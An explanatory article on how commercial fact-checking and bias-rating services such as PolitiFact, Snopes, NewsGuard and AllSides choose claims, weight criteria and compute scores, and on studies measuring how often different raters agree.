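# Who checks commercial fact-checking and bias-rating services

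## What fact-checking and bias-rating services sell

Fact-checking and bias-rating services judge claims and news outlets, then publish, sell or license their judgments. Some are companies and others are nonprofits. They offer three products. A *verdict* is a judgment on a single claim, such as "False" or "Half True". A *credibility score* is a number or grade for a whole news outlet's journalistic practice. A *lean rating* places an outlet or an article on a left-right political scale. A *rater* is any organisation, person or AI model that makes such judgments, and the *rated party* is the speaker, outlet or chatbot being judged.

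PolitiFact and Snopes are well-known American services that publish verdicts on claims. PolitiFact started in 2007 as a Florida newspaper's election-year project, and the nonprofit Poynter Institute now owns it. PolitiFact's journalists rate politicians' statements on the Truth-O-Meter, a scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Snopes does similar work but focuses more on rumours and viral posts.

NewsGuard, which the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded in 2018, sells credibility scores from 0 to 100. It had rated 38,742 news sources by February 2026, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that opened its lawsuit against the US Federal Trade Commission. These included 12,765 websites, as well as podcasts, television and social media sources. Media Bias/Fact Check grades outlets for factual reporting, from "Very High" to "Very Low", and has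 done 10,808 reviews since its launch, according to its *About This Data*.

The main providers of lean ratings are AllSides, with over 2,400 rated sources, and Ad Fontes Media, with more than 4,770. AllSides sorts outlets into five categories from Left to Right, and AllSides (2023) warned on its chart that the ratings "do not reflect accuracy or credibility". Ad Fontes Media, by contrast, plots each outlet on a chart with political bias on one axis and reliability on the other, and Media Bias/Fact Check publishes a lean rating beside its factual grade. Buyers have to distinguish the two kinds of rating, because knowing that an outlet is far left or centrist does not tell them whether it gets its facts right.

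### One rating from start to finish

Conservatives opposed to Donald Trump founded The Bulwark, an American news and commentary site. In December 2025 AllSides moved it three categories at once, from Lean Right to Left, with a score of −3.57 on a scale from −6 to +6. AllSides (2026) published an account of how this happened, so the rating is easy to follow.

AllSides sampled The Bulwark by collecting headlines and articles from its homepage over several days, then drawing 15 headlines and 7 full articles at random. The random draw stops staff from picking the most inflammatory pieces, but someone still chose the homepage and the days. AllSides also typically leaves broadcast material out of its ratings. Ad Fontes Media instead takes the articles that an outlet features most prominently over several news cycles. NewsGuard chooses which outlets to rate by audience. In each of nine countries,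 it has covered the sites that make up at least 95% of online engagement with news, according to its *FAQ*. PolitiFact's staff look for the "most newsworthy and significant" claims, according to *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, so the many less newsworthy claims go unchecked.

The next component is the rubric, the list of criteria and their weights. AllSides asked its reviewers what political bias they perceived in each piece, using a scale it had fixed beforehand. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* bases most of the score for lean on the economic and social positions that an outlet promotes. The difference could matter a good deal for a site like The Bulwark, because all three articles that AllSides cites as examples of Left content concern Trump or his administration's policies. A rater has to decide whether hostility to a Republican president is left-wing in itself, even when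 the writers are conservatives, and AllSides leaves that to its reviewers' perception. In *Bias Busters* (2025), a survey of the field for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the journalism professor Joan Donovan compared some of these organisations to "a referee in a game that has very few rules".

Six people then judged the sample independently, two from the left, two from the centre and two from the right. Four rated The Bulwark as Left on average, and the other two, one from the left and one from the centre, rated it as Lean Left. The editorial choice at this stage is who sits on the panel. A politically balanced panel guards against one side's prejudices, but it may include nobody who knows much about a subject such as national security strategy. AllSides also runs surveys in which members of the public rate articles without seeing the brand; AllSides (2025) reported one with 543 participants.

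The other raters use quite different juries:

- Ad Fontes Media seats three analysts, one each from left, centre and right, in a live video call. They score an article separately, then compare scores and adjust them if necessary, according to Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology*.
- At NewsGuard one analyst drafts the assessment and editors review it. About five people work on each website, and an analyst asks the outlet for comment if it seems likely to fail a criterion.
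- At Media Bias/Fact Check several people may contribute research, but one primary editor has final authority.
- At PolitiFact the writer recommends a verdict, and a panel of at least three editors decides, as PolitiFact described the process.

AllSides arrived at −3.57 by turning each judgment into a number, averaging across reviewers and giving full articles more weight than headlines. That weighting is also a choice, and it matters for any outlet whose headlines are more extreme than its stories. Ad Fontes Media uses a secret formula in which low-quality articles pull an outlet's average down and highly biased ones pull it away from the center. NewsGuard, by contrast, publishes its points. Each of its nine criteria is pass-fail, so an outlet gets all of the points for a criterion or none. The company concedes in its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* that this can make scores less precise,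 but argues that partial credit is not feasible when people have to rate thousands of sites.

Finally, AllSides converts the score to a label. The line between Left and Lean Left is −3.00, and The Bulwark is rated Left because it scored a little over half a point to the left of that. If the six reviewers counted equally, one of them would have had to score it about three and a half points further right, on a twelve-point scale, to change the label. That margin is fairly comfortable for this panel, but it might not hold with a different panel or in a different week. Reuters is closer to a boundary. AllSides scored it −0.8, which counts as Center, and −1.00 would make it Lean Left.

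The key number in a credibility scoring system is the *cut-off*, the score below which an outlet no longer counts as credible. NewsGuard's is 60. In July 2022 Fox News fell 12.5 points to 57, a drop that failing a single criterion can cause. It had passed ever since NewsGuard launched but now received a red label, according to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2022). NewsGuard has since replaced its red and green icons with the score itself, arguing that a number is more nuanced, but it still describes every site below 60 as "unreliable".

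The Bulwark was the first outlet that AllSides rated with this survey method, so its old label came from a different method. Some of the three-category jump may reflect a change at The Bulwark and some may reflect the change of method, but readers can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

### Who acts on the ratings

Ordinary readers are the most visible users. NewsGuard subscribers see an icon beside links in search results and social media feeds, and can click through to a "Nutrition Label", a written report explaining the score. AllSides, which uses its ratings to present the same story from several political sides, told CJR that it has several million users a month. Most readers never see the larger commercial uses.

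Advertisers mostly buy online space through software that places an advertisement on many sites at once. An average campaign of this kind runs on 44,000 websites, according to an Association of National Advertisers figure cited by NewsGuard. Advertisers don't check every site, so their advertisements can appear in embarrassing places. NewsGuard reported that in 2019 the insurer GEICO was unintentionally the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, a site that the Kremlin controls. *Brand safety* is the business of keeping advertisements away from content that advertisers want to avoid. A buyer can use NewsGuard's scores to exclude some sites and target others. NewsGuard's 12,765 rated websites could cover at most 29% of the sites in an average campaign, although many of the remaining sites are presumably not news outlets.

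Platforms have used verdicts in a similar way. Under the partnerships that PolitiFact described in about 2022, Facebook and TikTok flagged suspect posts, PolitiFact judged whether they were accurate, and the platforms alone decided what to do about them, including whether to remove them. This division of labour recurs throughout the industry, with raters supplying judgments and others deciding the consequences. It gives raters a fair reply to accusations of censorship, but it also lets each organisation blame the other when the rated party complains.

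Researchers use ratings as data. For *NELA-GT-2018*, Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019) collected 713,534 articles from 194 outlets and attached labels from eight assessment sites, including NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, AllSides and PolitiFact. They called these labels "ground truth", the usual machine-learning term for the answers a program should learn to reproduce. Checking each article by hand would have taken too long, so they proposed giving each article its outlet's label. This is sensible for building a large dataset, but it treats a careful report in a bad newspaper as a bad report. About 40 of the 194 outlets had no label from any of the eight sites.

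AI developers are a newer group of customers, and AI models now also do some of the rating. Anyone can ask a chatbot whether a claim is true and get a verdict within seconds. Ad Fontes Media uses only human ratings for its public chart, but it also supplies business customers with daily "human-plus-AI" ratings of newly published articles. CJR found that nearly all of the companies in the field use AI to some extent. Media Bias/Fact Check, however, uses tools such as ChatGPT only for copyediting, not for gathering evidence or assigning scores.

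In the second, human-made ratings guide a model. Companies license the data so that their chatbots can favour reliable outlets and avoid repeating known falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Report March 2026* (2026) names AI companies among its paying licensees, alongside platforms, advertising agencies, brands, governments and researchers. Customers can receive the scores as a continuous feed in their own software. Ratings may therefore shape the answers people get even if they never visit a rating site.

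### Agreement and validity

All of these customers need to know whether the ratings are any good, and the services often answer by citing how well their judges agree. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often two judges give the same item the same rating. It is easy to confuse with *validity*, which is whether a rating measures what it claims to measure. Judges can agree often even when their ratings aren't valid.

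Suppose a local newspaper, citing a police statement, reports that a flood killed 40 people, but the police made a typing error and the flood killed four. Three trained analysts, from the left, the centre and the right, all rate the article highly reliable because it names its source, its tone is sober and its headline matches the text. All three agree and are wrong, and adding thirty more analysts with the same training would not help, because they would look for the same signs of quality. To find the error, somebody would have to check the number with the police.

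Low agreement is still a bad sign, because if trained analysts cannot agree on an article's score, the score depends on who rated it. Vanessa Otero, the founder of Ad Fontes Media, wrote for Poynter that her left, right and centre analysts arrived at "highly consistent" scores. This is evidence that people with different politics can learn to apply one rubric in the same way, but it does not show whether the rubric is the right one. The company acknowledges in its *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021) that all its scores rely on "an assumption" that its chart is a valid way to rate news.

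The same caution applies when whole organisations agree. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* quotes Jana Lasser of the University of Graz, whose team studied NewsGuard's database, as noting that earlier research had found its ratings in line with those of other raters. The raters may agree because they are all right, because they reward the same habits, such as publishing corrections, or because they draw on one another. When Media Bias/Fact Check grades an outlet, it counts the fact-checks by other organisations that the outlet has failed, and it names PolitiFact and Snopes among the approved fact-checkers. PIEGraph's *Methods and Data*, the documentation for a university tool that uses Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, says that NewsGuard gives Media Bias/Fact Check 100 out of 100.

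### When many buyers use the same rating

A mistaken rating does more damage when everybody relies on it. If 100 advertisers each vet a sound local newspaper on their own, and each has a one in ten chance of wrongly rejecting it, about ten will stay away and the newspaper will survive. If all 100 instead use a single rating with the same chance of error, the newspaper has a nine in ten chance of keeping every advertiser and a one in ten chance of losing them all at once. The average number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, but when advertisers share a rating, one buyer's better judgment can no longer offset another's mistake.

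A shared rating with published reasons also gives a newspaper one place to appeal, and a correction reaches every customer, whereas 100 private blacklists might never be discovered. NewsGuard says its contacts with publishers have led more than 2,000 websites to improve their credibility or transparency practices. It also says it has less than 0.1% of the market for advertisers' brand-safety tools. If that is right, few outlets are likely to lose most of their advertising over a NewsGuard score alone.

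Market share is a poor guide to influence in research, though, because labels are easy to copy. The dataset of Nørregaard and colleagues averages nearly 3,700 articles per outlet, so one wrong outlet label could mislabel thousands of articles for every program that learns from them. Media Bias/Fact Check cites a count of 372 scholarly papers that refer to or use its ratings. Its low-credibility ratings also supply the Iffy Index, a list of unreliable sites, and peer-reviewed studies, media guides and misinformation tools use that list, according to Hearing Voices. An error in a fact-checker's verdict can therefore affect an outlet's grade, then the index, and then a study whose readers have never heard of the original claim.

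## How fact-checkers choose claims and how often they agree

Politicians and social media users make far more factual claims than anyone can check, so fact-checkers have to choose, and none of the large organisations chooses at random. According to *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023), PolitiFact's editors ask whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, sounds wrong or misleading, is significant, is likely to be repeated, and would make a typical person wonder if it is true. The Washington Post's Fact Checker column relies heavily on readers' suggestions, and Snopes follows its readers' interests on any subject. FactCheck.org keeps to claims of national significance and typically drops a claim once it appears to be true.

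A fact-checker that drops true claims will publish mostly "False" verdicts, no matter how honest the speakers are. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes' had a verdict of "True" or "Mostly True".

Ordinary people seem to question a different mix of claims than fact-checkers do. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 queries from January and February 2026 in which users of X asked Grok, the platform's AI model, whether a post was true. Of the posts it answered about, Grok rated 40% true, 38% false, and most of the rest mixed. Grok makes mistakes, and social media posts are not the same as politicians' statements, but Grok's errors would have to run heavily in one direction to explain the gap between 40% and PolitiFact's 11%. Community Notes, X's crowd-written fact-checks, are even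 more lopsided, because X displays a note only if it marks the post as potentially misleading. Volunteers still wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in this sample, but X showed none of them beneath the posts.

### What a share of "False" verdicts measures

PolitiFact publishes a scorecard for each politician it checks often, but the share of "False" verdicts is not a reliable measure of honesty because it depends on which statements get checked. Suppose two senators each make 1,000 factual statements in a year, 50 of them false. A fact-checker looks at 40 statements by the first senator, who is running for president and attracts more complaints, and finds 30 of them false. It looks at 20 statements by the second and finds 10 false. The scorecards show 75% and 50% false, a difference that comes entirely from which statements somebody sent in or noticed, since both senators spoke falsely 5%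 of the time.

The same problem affects comparisons between parties. In 2011, Eric Ostermeier reported on the site Smart Politics that PolitiFact rated Republican statements false at three times the rate of Democratic ones. This ratio could result from Republicans saying more false things or from PolitiFact picking more of their doubtful statements to check.

The choice of claims affects comparisons between individual fact-checkers. Lee and colleagues found that some Snopes writers gave unusually many "False" ratings, while others gave many "True" or "Mixture" ratings. They attributed this to different expertise, which is plausible, since a writer who covers internet hoaxes will meet more falsehoods than one who covers history. But a strict writer with an ordinary mix of claims would also give many "False" ratings. An editor would have to assign claims at random to distinguish between these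 explanations.

The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued in 2013 that fact-checkers' methods of selecting statements, weighing evidence and reaching judgments don't meet the standards of scientific inquiry. Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had made the selection error they criticised, by drawing their examples from organisations that do not check facts regularly or consistently. That is a fair criticism of their evidence, but the scorecards still have a selection problem, because even an organisation that checks facts every day chooses which ones to check.

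A better defence is that journalists have no reason to sample at random. Most of what a politician says in a week is dull and true, and staff would spend their time checking it while an important falsehood went unanswered. Selecting claims by newsworthiness is sensible for that job, and is a problem only when somebody adds up the verdicts and treats the total as if it came from a representative sample.

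Fact-checkers rarely check some politicians' claims. Journalists at local American fact-checking outlets checked more than 1,300 claims between January 2022 and election day that year, but thousands more went unchecked, according to the Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*. A state legislator with no "False" verdicts may be careful with facts or may live in a state without a fact-checker.

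### How rarely two organisations check the same claim

A verdict can be tested by comparing it with another fact-checker's verdict on the same claim, but usually there isn't one. For *FACTors*, Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025) gathered 118,112 English-language fact-checks from 39 organisations, going back to 1995. These covered 113,762 different claims, and only 2,977 of them (2.6%) had been checked by more than one organisation. The software matched claims by similarity of wording and meaning, with a strict threshold, so it will have missed some pairs. Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues also cite a collection in 95 languages in which about 10% of claims had been checked more than once.

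The overlap depends a good deal on how much each organisation checks. During Donald Trump's first term, the Washington Post tried to catalogue every false or misleading statement he made, and counted 30,573. Markowitz and colleagues took 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated "Half True" or worse and found 397 of them (77.4%) in the Post's database. Those matches make up about 1% of the Post's entries. Of 100 PolitiFact fact-checks of Trump that the researchers sampled, FactCheck.org had covered 21 and Snopes eight.

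Studies of agreement can therefore cover only the small and unusual group of claims that two newsrooms independently chose to check. These claims are probably more prominent than average and may be easier to settle, so good agreement on them does not guarantee good agreement on the rest.

### Percentages and kappa

A plain percentage of matching verdicts can flatter two raters, because if both say "False" most of the time they will often agree by accident. *Kappa* corrects for this:

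kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 claims, each calls 90 of them false and 10 true, and they agree on 90. If they had assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, we would expect both to say "False" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims and "True" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.44.

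This is low for two raters who agree on 90% of claims because they often disagree about which claims are true. They disagree on ten claims, and since each said "False" 90 times, those ten must split evenly, five in each direction. That leaves 85 claims that both called false and five that both called true. So when one rater calls a claim true, the other agrees only half the time.

If the same two raters had each called half of the claims true and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. Kappa depends on the mix of claims as well as on the raters. Fact-checkers choose mostly false claims, so their kappas tend to be lower than their percentage agreement suggests. Researchers often call a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though these bands are only a convention. Cohen's kappa applies to two raters and Fleiss'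 kappa to larger groups.

### Agreement is weakest in the middle of the scale

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared 1,178 fact-checks by PolitiFact with 325 by the Washington Post's Fact Checker, all of statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. Only 77 statements appeared in both sets, so about one fact-check in ten had a counterpart. The two organisations agreed on 49 of the 77, or 64%. They agreed fairly often on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the "Half True" and "Mostly False" range. Lim suspects this is partly because politicians often make their claims deliberately ambiguous.

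The working paper for this research gave a different figure, a kappa of 0.52, and described "little agreement". Its abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017). The published abstract is milder and omits the kappa. Fact-checkers had argued over the draft before publication. Poynter (2017) called the study imperfect but conceded that rating claims is "an editorial, not a scientific, method", and that editors' standards may drift over time.

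Markowitz and colleagues found much the same pattern in Trump's statements. They compared PolitiFact's ratings with the Post's, which range from one to four "Pinocchios", for 109 statements that both had rated. The correlation was 0.45, where 1 would mean that the ratings rise and fall together perfectly. Agreement was nearly perfect for statements that PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire", but for those it rated "Half True", the number of Pinocchios looked almost random. For example, when Trump said that he had won awards for environmental protection, the Post gave him four Pinocchios. PolitiFact rated the claim "Half True" because he had once received a personal award for donating land in New York State after failing to build a golf course there.

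Markowitz and colleagues conclude that the organisations agree almost completely on whether a statement is false and differ only over how false it is. Their data don't fully support this, because the Post's database contained only statements with two to four Pinocchios. It left out anything the Post considered true, so there was little room for the two organisations to disagree about whether a statement was false. The researchers did look for the 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated "True" or "Mostly True", and found only one in the Post's list. That is reassuring, but they searched only for verbatim matches and would have missed a paraphrase. The missing top of the scale probably also lowered the correlation, since ratings correlate less when their range is narrow. Michelle Amazeen compared PolitiFact's and FactCheck.org's ratings of political advertisements from the 2008 campaign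 and found a correlation of 0.66.

*VeriTaS* (2026), a collection of fact-checks for testing AI systems, offers a good explanation of why the middle of the rating scale is so hard. It treats labels such as "half true" and "three Pinocchios" as blends of several judgments, and separates whether a claim is true from whether missing context leaves a false impression. A flatly false claim fails the first test, so editors don't need to combine judgments. When a claim is literally accurate but misleading, or wrong in detail but right in substance, each editor has to decide how much weight to give each judgment. Fact-checkers publish definitions of their grades, but phrases such as "partially accurate" leave plenty of room for interpretation.

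### One contradiction in 749 claims

The most encouraging result in this literature comes from Lee and colleagues, who compared 11,639 Snopes articles with 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. A program searched for pairs of claims with similar wording and found 749 Snopes claims with a match at PolitiFact. The two organisations gave identical ratings to 521 of these, or 69.6%. After studying the other 228 by hand, the authors concluded that only one was a real contradiction. They sorted the 228 as follows:

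- In 98 cases the two rating scales differ. Snopes has labels such as "Miscaptioned", "Scam" and "Satire" that PolitiFact lacks.
- In 59 cases the two organisations focused on different aspects of the claim.
- In 57 cases the claims were similar but the key fact was different.
- In 13 cases Snopes had rated a claim "Unproven" and PolitiFact found it false.
- The remaining case was the contradiction. Ben Carson, a Republican politician, had written that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Snopes took this to mean immigrants and rated a claim about his position "Mostly True". PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and chose "Mostly False".

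Of the other 227 cases, it is mostly fair to set aside the 98 in which the fact-checkers used different rating scales. If a real photograph circulates with a false caption, Snopes can rate it "Miscaptioned" while PolitiFact has to pick something like "False", even though they agree about the photograph. But the choice of label would still matter to a platform that treats satire more gently than lies.

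The 13 disagreements caused by timing can also fairly be excused. In one, Snopes looked into a rumour that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack and found it unproven. PolitiFact rated it false three days later. But PolitiFact's article cited the Snopes one, so the two verdicts were not fully independent.

The 59 differences of focus are harder to accept. In 2022 a claim spread that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise. Snopes rated it "False" and PolitiFact "Mostly False". Both knew that salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact was slightly more lenient because that year's spending bill had increased lawmakers' office budgets. Lee and colleagues call this a difference in focus, but it is also an ordinary difference of judgment, because the two organisations weighed the same facts differently. A measure of agreement should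 capture such differences.

The pay-raise case is mild, since neither article would leave a reader believing in the raise, but some of the 59 must have been more serious. When Lee and colleagues merged "False" with "Mostly False" and "True" with "Mostly True", the number of divergences fell only from 228 to 193. The other four causes account for 169 cases in total, so at least 24 of the 59 must have remained after the merger. In those cases, the two organisations placed the claim in different bands, such as "Mostly False" and "Half True".

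Lee and colleagues were right to discard the 57 mismatched claims. For example, Snopes had confirmed that five people died during the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, while PolitiFact had rejected a claim that only one person died that day, and these verdicts are compatible. But all mismatched pairs should be excluded from the calculation, and nobody checked the 521 agreements for them. In a test on Lim's data, about a quarter of the pairs that the program proposed were not true matches. Exactly a quarter of the hand-checked pairs were also mismatches. If the same is true of the agreements, around 130 of them pair different claims that received the same rating, which can easily happen when most verdicts are "False".

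This has a fairly small effect on the agreement rate. Removing the 57 known mismatches raises it to 75%, and removing another 130 mismatches from the agreements would lower it back to 70%. The true rate of identical ratings is probably between the two. A more serious problem is that the second review covered only disagreements, so it could change a disagreement to an agreement but never the reverse.

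How often Snopes and PolitiFact disagree depends on what counts as disagreement. They contradict each other outright on about one in 700 shared claims, but they publish different labels for a quarter or more of them. Excluding differences due to rating scales and timing, but counting differences of focus, leaves 60 disagreements among 692 properly matched claims, or about 9%. This last figure seems the most useful to a reader, and it still reflects rather good agreement.

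### Fact-checkers who did not choose the claims

Snopes and PolitiFact chose their own claims and could drop any they couldn't settle. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) instead gave three experienced freelance fact-checkers the same 207 news articles. The articles came from Facebook, whose software had selected them because they concerned civic or health topics, looked likely to be false or were spreading widely. Each fact-checker researched the articles independently and rated each one true, misleading, false or not possible to determine.

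All three fact-checkers gave the same rating to 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38. The disagreements do not seem to come from carelessness. The fact-checkers had first completed a trial on 20 articles, with feedback, and the researchers who discussed the disagreements with them found reasoned differences and no sloppiness. Agreement was lower on political articles, where the average correlation between two fact-checkers' more detailed accuracy scores was 0.56, compared with 0.69 for non-political articles.

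Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, gave fact-checkers a similar task with less time. Each day the researchers selected popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites on the left and the right, and from low-quality sites with no clear lean. Professional fact-checkers from leading national news organisations, usually five per article, had to judge them within a day or so of publication, when there is often no published fact-check to rely on. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, which the researchers call quite low. In the first of the paper's five experiments, "could not determine" was the most common verdict for 16 of 155 articles.

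Newer studies found similar levels of agreement. Wack and Warren cite a 2026 study by Renault and colleagues in which three hired professionals rated 188 social media posts and agreed 59.3% of the time. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news, experts judged whether individual claims were true. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.39 on the main set of claims and 0.47 on another. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Nobody has polled all the states, so an expert has to decide how many examples are enough.

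Agreement is much better on claims that a table of figures can settle. The annotators of *TSVer* (2025) judged statistical claims from 41 fact-checking sites against data series and reached a kappa of 0.77. This means they agreed about 83% of the time, because *TSVer* uses a generous variant of kappa that sets chance agreement at only 25%, assuming that a blind rater would use each of the four labels equally often. Even allowing for this, the agreement is well above what professionals reached on news articles. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the claims rather than the people judging them.

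### Why the studies seem to conflict

The share of identical ratings is much the same in three studies that describe agreement differently: Lee and colleagues report high agreement, Lim reports that fact-checkers disagree more than one might suppose, and Allen and colleagues report a kappa that counts as only fair. The share is also close to the figures from Renault's study and from Lelo's study in Brazil. According to Altuncu and colleagues, Lelo found matching verdicts in 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks by five organisations during the 2022 presidential election.

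| Study | Who chose the items | Items compared | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Snopes and PolitiFact | 749 | 70% |
| Lelo | Five Brazilian fact-checkers | 142 | 68% |
| Lim | PolitiFact and the Washington Post | 77 | 64% |
| Allen and colleagues | Facebook's software and the researchers | 207 | 63% (average pair) |
| Renault and colleagues | The researchers | 188 | 59% |

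The rows are not strictly comparable, because the scales have different numbers of grades and raters agree more easily when there are fewer. Still, five studies with different raters, countries and types of claim all found agreement rates between 59% and 70%. Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from how they analyzed these results. Lee and colleagues looked for innocent explanations of the remaining 30% and found them for nearly all the disagreements. Allen and colleagues subtracted the agreement expected by chance. Both methods are legitimate ways to address different questions, and a fact-checker defending its record will naturally cite the first kind of result, while a critic will cite the second.

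Two fact-checkers' ratings can correlate strongly even if they rarely match. If the Post were always exactly one grade harsher than PolitiFact, the two would never give the same rating, but their correlation would be perfect. Amazeen's correlation of 0.66 is therefore compatible with a modest rate of identical ratings. It is a good measure for ranking statements from better to worse, but a poor one for a platform that acts whenever a post crosses a fixed line.

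In *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015) compared the three largest American fact-checkers by topic rather than by their verdicts on single statements. They asked whether the fact-checkers gave citizens consistent guidance on whether climate change exists, how much influence racism has and what consequences the national debt will have. They found substantial differences in both the questions the fact-checkers asked and the answers they gave. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the fact-checkers agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had looked at racism. These results are partly about which claims fact-checkers choose to check. Two organisations can each be right about every statement they check and still leave their readers with opposite impressions of the national debt, if one mostly checks people who exaggerate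 the danger and the other mostly checks people who dismiss it.

Verdicts at the ends of the scale are the safest to buy or reuse. A "Pants on Fire" from PolitiFact would probably have drawn a similar rating from the Post, whereas a "Half True" is weak evidence of what another organisation would have decided. Combining several people's ratings also makes them more reliable. Allen and colleagues had a second panel, of four professional journalists, rate the same 207 articles. Within each panel, individual members' ratings correlated with their colleagues' at between 0.6 and 0.7 on average, but the two panels' average ratings correlated at 0.81, because averaging partly cancels out individual differences. PolitiFact's three-editor vote may have a similar but weaker effect, since its editors share house rules and discuss each case.

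## How a news outlet's credibility score is calculated

Among the credibility scores for whole outlets, NewsGuard's is the easiest to take apart, because NewsGuard publishes its criteria and the points for each. It last updated them on April 14, 2026:

| Criterion | Points | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | Visitors risk being significantly misled on important topics |
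| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | Taking quotes out of context |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 | No published correction in the past 12 months |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | One-sided story selection from an undisclosed point of view |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | Headlines that often don't match the story |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | Naming the owner only in the terms of service |
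| Labels advertising | 7.5 | Marking paid articles with a vague phrase such as "From Our Partners" |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 | No way to contact the editor |
| Names its writers | 5 | Bylines with first names or pseudonyms only |

The last four criteria concern disclosure and together carry 25 points. The point values are the same as those listed in *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2022), but NewsGuard has since reworded the heaviest criterion. In 2022, a site failed it by repeatedly producing clearly and significantly false stories that it did not quickly correct. Now a site fails if false or "egregiously misleading" content reaches a level that NewsGuard judges to show a clear disregard for accuracy. The newer wording covers more kinds of bad journalism but leaves more to the analyst's judgment.

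### From an analyst's draft to a published score

The analyst who drafts a Nutrition Label, a trained journalist, examines the site's content, ownership, financing and corrections, then marks each criterion as a pass or fail. After the outlet has had a chance to comment on any likely failure, at least one senior editor and NewsGuard's co-chief executives review the label. The published version names its writer and editors and includes any relevant reply from the outlet. An outlet that still disagrees can send a complaint, which NewsGuard promises to publish and link from the label, but the company does not describe any appeal to an outside party.

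NewsGuard then updates the rating periodically. In 2019 it did so every three months, according to News Literacy Matters' *What is NewsGuard and how does it work* (2019), but the interval has since grown. Between 2019 and 2024 NewsGuard reviewed each source every 249 days on average, and a score changed only about every 570 days, according to a summary of research on the database on Fabio Giglietto's website. Reviewing all 12,288 sources in the database at the end of that period every 249 days would mean about 49 reviews a day, including weekends, so the chief executives can't be spending long on most labels.

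Some of NewsGuard's rules have odd effects. To meet the corrections standard, a site must have published at least one correction a year, whether or not it has a written corrections policy. This stops outlets from earning points with a policy they never use, but a small, careful site with nothing to correct could lose 12.5 points. A site that carries no advertising automatically gets the 7.5 points for labelling ads. An outlet that withholds its reporters' names because naming them would put them in danger still loses five points, which NewsGuard concedes is a weakness of its system.

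### What the weights do

An outlet that fails only NewsGuard's two most heavily weighted criteria, on false content and responsible reporting, loses 40 points and scores 60. This is enough to pass the cut-off, and NewsGuard describes outlets in that band as "Credible with Exceptions". An outlet that fails only the four disclosure criteria scores 75, which counts as "Generally Credible". An outlet that fails only the false-content criterion scores 78 and falls in the same band.

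These last two results seem perverse together, since one outlet hides its owner and the other misleads its readers. But few outlets are likely to fail on false content alone, because NewsGuard also lists it as a reason to fail responsible reporting. Deceptive headlines tend to go with false content too, and the summary on Giglietto's website gives a correlation of 0.9 between those two criteria. An outlet that fails all three criteria scores at most 50. The judgment about false content has a published weight of 22 points, but it can therefore lower an outlet's score by 50.

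Other weights would change who passes:

| Weights | Fails false content and responsible reporting | Fails all four disclosure criteria |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard's | 60, passes | 75, passes |
| Equal for all nine criteria | 78, passes | 56, fails |
| 40 for false content, the rest scaled down | 46, fails | 81, passes |

If NewsGuard moved one point from headlines to false content, the outlet with 60 would drop to 59, just below the cutoff, and become "unreliable" without publishing anything new. There is no correct set of weights, because they depend on how bad someone thinks a hidden owner is compared with a false story. NewsGuard's weights are defensible, and because it publishes them, a buyer who disagrees can recalculate the score.

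### China Daily and Newsmax

In June 2026 the Washington Free Beacon complained in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* that NewsGuard rated Chinese propaganda above many American news sources. China Daily, which the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department runs, and the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN each scored 44.5 points. Newsmax, a conservative American outlet, scored 20, The Federalist 17.5 and One America News Network 22.5. The Free Beacon worried that chatbots trained on such scores would learn the same ranking.

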